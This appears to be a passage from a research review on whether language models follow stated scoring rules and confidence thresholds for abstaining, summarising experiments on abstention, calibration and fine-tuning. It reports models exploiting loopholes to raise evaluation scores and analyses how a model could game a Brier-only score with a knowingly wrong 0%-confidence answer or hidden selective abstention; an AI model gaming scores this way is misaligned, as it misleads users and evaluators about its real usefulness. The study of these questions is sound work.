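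GPT-4o was much too cautious, whereas the models that Wang and colleagues tested were not cautious enough. Moon reports that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. With four options, even a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right, so a model following that threshold would never abstain. The prompt may have made abstaining sound attractive by describing it as a request for expert advice.

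The other three models also used their confidence when deciding whether to answer, but weighted it differently against the threshold. A one-point rise in confidence should offset a one-point rise in the threshold. It offset 1.49 points for Qwen 80B, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma 3 27B.

Gemma's result comes from a prompt chosen specifically for it. With the prompt used for the other models, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of it and chose the one under which Gemma always abstained at a threshold of 100%. This shows that Gemma can respond to a threshold under a suitable prompt, but not that it usually does. The researchers also left a Llama model out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions in an earlier part of the study.

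That earlier part gave better evidence that models can use their confidence to decide whether to answer, even if they fail to apply a threshold stated in the prompt. The prompt stated no threshold and only warned that some questions might have no correct option. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions, and its confidence predicted which ones far better than the questions' difficulty or wording did. The researchers also changed Gemma's confidence directly, by adding to its internal activity a pattern that distinguished confident answers from doubtful ones. Abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest push towards doubt to 7.0% with the strongest push towards confidence.

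### One added line against three thresholds

Moon tested whether models were responding to the threshold or to the mention of abstaining. The main experiment used twelve openly available models with three to eight billion parameters, drawn from four families at three stages of training each. They answered 500 short factual questions with and without the rule, which was worded as in Kalai and colleagues. In half the conditions, Moon added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain".

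| Average share of questions on which the models abstained | No rule | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 0.75$ | $t = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the added line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a model that follows the rule can never answer more questions as the penalty for errors rises.

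Abstention rose from 4% with no rule to 91% with both the rule and the line. The line alone raised it to 54%, so much of the increase occurred without a stated penalty. Comparing only the first two prompts is therefore not enough to show that the models understood the stakes.

Other wordings at the 75% threshold had effects of similar size. The model abstained 24% of the time when the prompt stated the rule as a three-point penalty, and 35% and 10% of the time under two paraphrases. It abstained 55% of the time when the prompt dropped the threshold and told it to say "I don't know" if it didn't know. Asking for an answer of a few words lowered abstention to 9%, so the added line probably worked by naming the reply "I abstain" rather than by asking for brevity.

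Without the line, abstention was only 24% at the lowest threshold and still didn't rise at higher ones, so the lack of a rise isn't just because 93% leaves little room for one. Moon also tested eight other models of up to 32 billion parameters. With the line, four of them abstained on 38% to 66% of questions, and raising the threshold increased this by at most 3.4 percentage points.

Alternatively, the models may have thought nearly all of their answers had less than a 50% chance of being right, in which case they should abstain at every threshold in the table. Moon accepts that the results with the added line mostly fit this explanation. One model would need to have given its answer less than a 50% chance on 483 of the 500 questions, and it was right on 32% of those when made to answer. If this explanation is right, the models were too pessimistic. Using a corrected estimate of each answer's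 chance of being right, a program could have answered 46% of the questions at the 50% threshold, with 71% of those answers correct.

Pessimism can't explain how the models behaved when the line was left out. If a model's beliefs stay the same, a consistent policy that declines a question at one threshold also declines it at any higher one. Moon compared each model's decisions on every question across five thresholds and found reversals of this pattern on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for one model. Some reversals may be due to chance, or to the stated threshold changing what the model believed.

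A good score doesn't prove that a model follows the threshold either. OLMo 2 32B, one of the larger models, scored 0.33 points per question at the 75% threshold without the added line, well above what always abstaining would score. But its abstention rate barely changed between the 50% threshold, where it abstained on 40% of questions, and the 90% threshold, where it abstained on 37%, so it scored well at 75% because a nearly fixed rate happened to suit that penalty.

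### What following the rule requires

According to Moon, to benefit from following a stated threshold, a model must have abstaining available as a reply, compare the threshold with a probability of being correct, and have and use a usable estimate of that probability. A model can meet any one of these conditions and fail another, which helps explain why the studies' results seem to conflict.

Whether the prompt offers a way to abstain has the largest effect on how often models do so. Besides Moon's added line and Gemma's change of prompt, Moon cites three examples. In *I-CALM*, an explicit "I don't know" instruction made Llama-3-8B stop answering most questions. *LLM abstention can be a prompt artifact* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that adding an "Unknown" option increased abstention on true-or-false questions. *Penalty-framed no-valid-option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) found that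 an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty. Differences in wording may therefore explain much of why the models tested by Wang and colleagues abstained less than GPT-4o did in the study by Kumaran and colleagues.

Moon tested whether models could compare a probability with the threshold when they didn't have to estimate the probability themselves. Moon showed each model a question and its own earlier answer, told it the answer's chance of being correct (for example, 70%), gave it the rule, and asked whether to submit the answer or abstain. With a stated chance of 70%, a model should submit at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 90%. The twelve main versions averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it perfectly.

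The models did better when Moon removed the question and the answer and left only the numbers. The average rose to 0.18, and versions of one model, Tulu 3, scored between 0.30 and 0.51. Wu, Tam and colleagues likewise found that models made better choices when given only the decision, or when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. So some models can compare a probability with a threshold but don't do so while also answering a question. Two larger models in Moon's study, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 even with the question included. But when these two had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about three points.

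Kalai and colleagues found that frontier models responded to the threshold, but Moon's four finished main models didn't when tested on similar questions. Greater capability could explain the difference, and in three model families Moon found that the larger model responded more when given the probability. But Wang and colleagues saw little response from several recent commercial models, which were told the points but not the threshold. No study has yet tested the same models with both the threshold prompt and the points-only prompt while holding everything else fixed, so we can't say how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from having to work out the threshold.

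To abstain at the right times, a model also needs a usable estimate of how likely it is to be correct, and it has to act on that estimate. An overconfident model, like the one that claims 90% and is right 60% of the time, can answer when it should abstain. A model can also ignore its own estimate. The models Moon tested answered only about six percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. This figure is uncertain, because their stated confidence was nearly always close to 100% and the result depended on how the grader recognised an abstention. A grader that looked only for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence missed many replies that avoided answering without saying so there.

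### Training a model to follow the threshold

Developers can try to train models to follow a stated threshold. One way is to use the penalty as the reward in reinforcement learning, state it in the prompt, and vary it from question to question. Moon describes two disappointing results with this approach. In *Mitigating LLM hallucination via behaviorally calibrated reinforcement learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that decisions remained insensitive to the stated threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues found that a single model trained on several penalties responded only weakly to the one in its prompt.

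Mohamadi and colleagues had more success when they trained a separate model for each penalty. At high penalties, these models did better than a single model with a threshold applied to its confidence afterwards. But each model was trained on only one penalty, so this doesn't show that a model can follow a stated one. Training with such rewards can also make a model abstain on everything, as Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Abstention as an action can kill both the reward gradient and the KL anchor*.

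Moon tried supervised fine-tuning instead, with examples that showed OLMo 3 7B when to answer and when to say "I don't know" at thresholds of 50% and 90%. Moon then tested thresholds that the training had left out:

| Stated threshold | Share answered after training on two thresholds | Share answered after training on four |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 64% |
| 50% | 31% | 27% |
| 75% | 1% | 5% |

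The model trained on thresholds of 50% and 90% answered fewer questions at 30% than at 50%, although a lower threshold should lead it to answer more. It had learned what to do at the two training thresholds but not what a threshold means. The learned caution was also easy to lose. Adding a request to keep the reply to a few words raised the share of questions it answered at 75% from 1% to more than 93%.

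Training on thresholds of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% worked better. The model answered less as the threshold rose. It scored higher than always abstaining at 40% and 60% but no better at 75%, all thresholds it had not seen in training. It also still lost its caution when asked to be brief. Moon ran this version only once and used 50% more examples, so the improvement may be partly due to extra training. On another model, Qwen2.5-7B, even training on two thresholds clearly raised the score at 75%, from −0.054 to 0.088 points per question, also in a single run.

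Moon also trained models to state better confidences, so that a program could compare them with the threshold. On OLMo 3, two of three attempts produced a model that stated 29% for nearly every answer. Its Brier score improved greatly, because its previous confidences had been close to 100%, but the program couldn't use a single repeated figure to choose which answers to keep. At a threshold of 75%, it rejected everything and scored zero. The same training worked on Qwen2.5-7B, where the program scored 0.074.

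### Applying the threshold outside the model

A program can apply the threshold without further training of the model. The model always gives an answer and a confidence, and the program releases the answer only if the confidence meets the threshold. Raising the threshold then can't increase the number of answers, which removes the reversals that Moon found.

Wang and colleagues used a program to submit or withhold each answer based on the model's stated confidence. This improved every model's score on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 and above, but none scored above zero, because the models were overconfident. On GPQA Diamond, three of the ten models finished slightly above zero. On GSM8K, the program slightly lowered GPT-5-nano's score, because the model was underconfident and the program withheld many correct answers.

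Kalai and colleagues used a check that doesn't require a model to state its confidence. They asked each model the question twice, had the same model judge whether the two answers agreed, and returned "I don't know" if they didn't. When the prompt stated a penalty of one point per error, the check raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55. It also raised the scores of the other two models, and of all four at the higher penalties. But when the prompt stated no rule and the test counted only correct answers, the check lowered every model's score, including GPT-5's, which fell from 0.49 to 0.42. A developer who wants a high score on such a test would therefore have a reason to leave the check out.

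Moon's program used a correction learned from questions with known answers. In a new conversation, Moon asked the model whether its answer was true or false and took the probability it gave to "true". A formula fitted to the known answers then converted this figure into a chance of being correct. The table compares the program with the added "I abstain" line, using scaled scores averaged over the twelve main versions:

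| Threshold | Share answered, added line | Share answered, program | Scaled score, added line | Scaled score, program | Scaled score, perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 46% | 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.237 |
| 75% | 9% | 17% | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 90% | 8% | 4% | −0.005 | 0.001 | 0.047 |

At the 50% threshold, the program did clearly better, probably because it answered more questions and not because it chose them better. It still scored less than half of what perfect selection would have. At 75%, the difference could be due to chance, and at 90% both methods scored close to zero.

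These results depend on correcting the confidences with questions similar to those in the test. When Moon fitted the correction on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, the program answered 29% of the questions at the 75% threshold and scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. When the correction was fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it made the program cautious, but the program still beat the added line at the 50% threshold. Without correction, the program lost heavily.

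The correction doesn't necessarily need many known answers if they come from the right kind of question. For OLMo 3 at the 75% threshold, the program lost 0.042 points per question when Moon fitted the correction on 100 known answers, but gained 0.023 with 200 and 0.036 with all 2,540.

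## Would a model adjust its answers to a scoring rule in ordinary tasks?

Experiments that tell a model the scoring rule create a situation that is rare in ordinary use. People ask chatbots for recipes, contract clauses and bug fixes, and they hardly ever include a formula for grading the reply. The idea of a model adjusting its answers to a score can therefore seem unrealistic.

Most ordinary requests contain no scoring rule for a model to adjust to. If a request did contain one, the model still might not respond to it, because it couldn't work out how to gain from the rule or wouldn't try. The evidence for that is much more mixed and depends on the rule.

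### What an ordinary request leaves out

A scoring rule needs a stated probability and an outcome that someone checks later. Most ordinary requests involve neither. If a person asks how long to roast a chicken, the model gives a time and a temperature without a probability, and nobody reports back on the result. Probabilities can also sound odd in conversation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a model saying it is "1/365 certain" of someone's birthday.

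A model could still try to infer how much harm a mistake would do the user, though users with different needs may type exactly the same question. Suppose one person wants the date of a battle for a pub quiz, another wants it for a bronze plaque, and the model is 80% sure of the date. If a wrong date in the quiz does as much harm as a right one does good, answering is worth $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ on average. If a wrong date on the plaque does nine times as much harm, answering is worth $0.8 - 1.8 = -1$, and the model should say that it isn't sure.

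*Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls it impractical to set penalties by real-world harm, because that harm is "specific to the problem, the target application, and the user group". A model that guesses at these harms is judging what the user needs rather than optimising a formula.

Users sometimes set a condition for answering in plain words. The same paper describes asking the language model DeepSeek-V3 for one author's birthday, with a request to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. This is one anecdote about a 2025 model, but it is consistent with other models' failures to follow numerical thresholds.

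When a request calls for a probability, the user has often already chosen the event. For example, a shopkeeper might ask how likely a delivery is to arrive by Friday. The shopkeeper wants the model's honest probability, which also gets the best expected Brier score, so the scoring rule gives the model no reason to change its answer.

### Would the user notice?

The Brier penalty alone gives a perfect score to an answer of random letters with 0% confidence. But a user who asked who painted a portrait would immediately see that this answer was useless, and so would a developer who checked accuracy as well as the Brier score.

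Users' attention is a good protection against nonsense, but selective giving up is much harder to spot. "I don't know" looks like modesty, and a user who gets one such reply can't tell whether the model had a guess with a 40% chance of being right. Tan and colleagues could measure what their models had lost by comparing them with copies they had trained on correctness alone, but an ordinary user can't make that comparison.

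### A score that pays nothing

Naming a score in a prompt gives the model no reward, and even a promise of payment may have little effect. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that offering money to Mistral 7B, a small open model, raised its rating of its own motivation before the task from 81.0 to 85.0, but its performance fell from 5.11 to 5.01. Threatening it with a loss of money raised the rating further, to 89.2, with no statistically significant change in performance. However, results from a model this small are weak evidence of what frontier models would do.

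The lack of payment is also weak evidence that a model would ignore a scoring rule, because models follow instructions without being paid. A model asked for a sonnet, for example, writes fourteen lines. If a prompt tells a model to get the highest possible score, a model that pursues the score is likewise following an instruction.

Some models pursue higher scores in ways nobody asked them to. NIST, the American standards agency, reported in 2025 that evaluators had found models exploiting loopholes to get higher scores in coding and agent evaluations. A post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, argues that such behaviour is not easily explained as following instructions. *why do models task game* describes three recent models that kept trying to complete tasks even when this went against their instructions.

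These reports suggest that models sometimes try to raise a score they can see. But passing a coding test is a familiar goal with an obvious measure of success. Giving up on doubtful questions to improve an average is a more unusual strategy, and a model would first have to discover that it raises the score.

### What a model would have to know about itself

Writing random letters takes almost no self-knowledge, but rules that also reward correct answers are more demanding. If a correct answer earns 1 point and the Brier penalty counts twice, an honest attempt earns $p(2p-1)$ on average and giving up earns zero:

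| Real chance of being right | Honest attempt | Effect of giving up instead |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.08 | gains 0.08 |
| 60% | +0.12 | loses 0.12 |

A model that confuses these two kinds of question loses more from each mistake than it gains from each success. Suppose it gives up on every question it estimates it has a 40% chance of getting right. If the real chance is 60% on more than two fifths of them, it would have done better to attempt them all and state accurate confidences.

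That comparison is a little harsh because it assumes the model would otherwise have stated an accurate confidence. A model that mistakes a 60% question for a 40% one would have said 40% and scored only 0.04. Compared with saying 40%, giving up scores higher overall until about two thirds of the model's judgements are wrong in this way.

Overconfidence has the opposite effect, making a model exploit the rule too rarely. If a model has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly but estimates 60%, it attempts the question, states 60%, and loses 0.16 on average when it could have lost nothing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes the general point that a rule with a stated threshold provides an incentive, but "it does not ensure that the model knows its true probability of success."

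On some questions, however, the only self-knowledge a model needs is that it is guessing. Suppose it guesses blindly among four options and states 25% confidence. Under the double-weight rule, a right answer then scores $1 - 2 \times 0.75^2 = -0.125$ and a wrong one scores $-2 \times 0.25^2 = -0.125$, so giving up would gain 0.125 either way.

### How well current models know their chances

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 models judge their answers to 200 short multiple-choice questions, each with four options. The questions were split equally between spatial puzzles, calculations, exact words from well-known texts, and details that only someone present could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model answered every question three times, giving a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. One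 human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and a minute for each question.

The last column of the table, calculated from the accuracy figures, gives the Brier score each model would have got if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score from stating overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
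| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 71% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 77% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The best models' confidences clearly helped distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored far better than it would have by stating 76% confidence every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored no better than it would have with a constant confidence, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored much worse than it would have with one, although it was one of the newer models. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

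The mix of questions probably makes the good models look better than they are. Nearly all of them did well on the calculations, and nobody should be confident about the kiosk question. A model can therefore get a good score by recognising the type of question, even if it can't tell which of two half-remembered facts is more likely to be right. Under a rule that gives credit for declining to answer, such a model would handle the kiosk question correctly but might still misjudge questions near the threshold.

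Some models refused to answer, most often when a question asked for an exact word. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each refusal as a randomly selected answer with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would have made the models that refused the hardest questions look better than they were.

This treatment also creates an odd incentive, because a model that minimised only its Brier score would refuse every question on which it was moderately sure. The average penalty is 0.1875 for a refusal and $p(1-p)$ for an honest attempt. The attempt's penalty is higher whenever $p$ is between 25% and 75%, reaching 0.25 at 50%.

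There is no sign that the models tested in ConfidenceBench adjusted their answers to the scoring rule. They answered between 55% and 83% of the questions correctly, and most of their refusals on exact-word questions were to avoid reproducing copyrighted text. But they might still adjust their answers if told the rule, because the prompt in this test didn't mention a score. It asked for an answer and a probability, and explained what 25, 50 and 100 meant.

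### Predicting success on harder work

Models are much worse at judging themselves when the work is hard and they have to predict success before starting. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, each of which it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It then gave its probability of settling each one and spent almost three weeks trying. The researchers excluded 13 conjectures, most of which turned out to be already solved or badly stated.

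On the remaining 87 problems, the model's average forecast was 62%, but it settled only nine (10%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50% every time. Its probabilities were still useful for ranking the problems, since it settled three of the eight it rated between 80% and 89% but only two of the 42 it rated between 50% and 59%.

This model rated its chance of success at 50% or more on all 87, so by its own estimates it would have gained nothing under the double-weight rule by giving up on any of them. Its average score would have been $0.103 - 2 \times 0.351$, or about −0.60, compared with zero for giving up on everything.

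The gap may exaggerate the model's usual overconfidence, because the model chose these problems itself. Anyone who picks tasks because they look promising will tend to pick ones they have overrated. Khaitan and colleagues also note that several problems had similar proofs, so the nine successes were not fully independent.

The same fault appears in more ordinary work, where the researchers rather than the model chose the tasks. *Blind Spots* (2026) describes an experiment in which models read descriptions of command-line tasks and estimated their chance of completing each one. All of them were overconfident. On one set of tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set, the models lowered their estimates by less than their success rates fell, so the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points.

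Experience doesn't reliably make models less overconfident. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that several frontier models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. After seeing examples of their own failures in the prompt, some models lowered their confidence and made better decisions, but others didn't.

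Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates. On that evidence, a model does badly under a rule because it misjudges its chances of success, and better self-knowledge would be enough to change its behaviour. Wang and colleagues found instead that their models kept answering even when their stated confidence was too low to justify it. The two studies used different kinds of task, and it isn't clear which result better indicates how a model would respond to a scoring rule in everyday work.

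### Where rules do turn up

Forecasting is the most obvious place to find a scoring rule outside a laboratory, and forecasting benchmarks usually publish theirs. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which introduces a test based on prediction markets, prints the Brier formula, and so does *WorldReasoner*. But a published rule is available to a model only if the prompt includes it, or if the paper appeared in the model's training data or search results.

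Of these two tests, only *WorldReasoner* gives a dishonest forecaster something to gain from knowing the rule, through the multiple-choice questions described earlier.

Some exams also state their scoring rules. India's JEE, an entrance exam for engineering colleges, and earlier versions of the American SAT have deducted marks for wrong answers and told candidates so. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes that mainstream tests of language models do the same, including those that ask a model to repair software. It argues that one model can do best at every confidence threshold for answering if the prompt states the threshold. If the prompt leaves it out, a cautious model scores better under heavy penalties and one that guesses more scores better under light penalties.

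Businesses also have reasons to tell a model what its errors cost. Suppose an insurer uses a model to classify claims. Each correct classification saves \$1 of a clerk's time, and each wrong one costs \$9 to fix. The model should classify a claim only if it is more than 90% sure, and pass the rest to a clerk. The insurer could put these figures in the prompt. Researchers have begun to build tests for such cases, including *UtilityBench* (2026), which measures how useful a model is when errors have different costs.

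The insurer wants the model to adjust its answers to the rule. Models have followed stated penalties poorly, so the insurer's main worry should be that the model won't adjust.

A scoring rule can also affect everyday answers without appearing in the prompt. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, developers tune their models to do well on tests that give no credit for "I don't know", which leaves the models "always in 'test-taking' mode". If that is right, a model that confidently gives someone's birthday wrong in a casual chat does so partly because of a scoring rule used during development. Leaving scores out of the prompt wouldn't prevent such errors, because the model isn't adjusting to anything the user wrote.

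Training on a rule that rewards giving up could in principle teach a model a similar habit, but it doesn't always. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with the logarithmic penalty, it learned to give a worthless answer with 0% confidence in a toy problem but not on HotpotQA. They believe the outcome depends on the data and the size of the model.

### Which tasks the objection covers

A model asked for a recipe or a bug fix would not adjust its answer to a scoring rule, because the request contains no rule and the user has no use for a deliberately bad answer. A model forecasting a fixed event under a proper rule may well be optimising the score, but its answers would look the same as honest forecasts, because a proper rule gives honest forecasts the best expected score.

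The objection doesn't apply to prompts that set a penalty for errors or a confidence threshold for answering. Such prompts are a small share of what people ask of models, but they can be routine when a model takes an exam or works under an insurer's instructions. A model that adjusts its answers in these cases is following its instructions.

That leaves tasks in which the model chooses its own answer, a program scores its stated confidence, and nobody looks at accuracy. *WorldReasoner* and ConfidenceBench would fit this description if they didn't also report accuracy. If the score in such a task is the Brier penalty alone, even a badly overconfident model could do well by writing an answer it knows is wrong and reporting 0% confidence in it. This doesn't show that it would do so after merely reading the rule.
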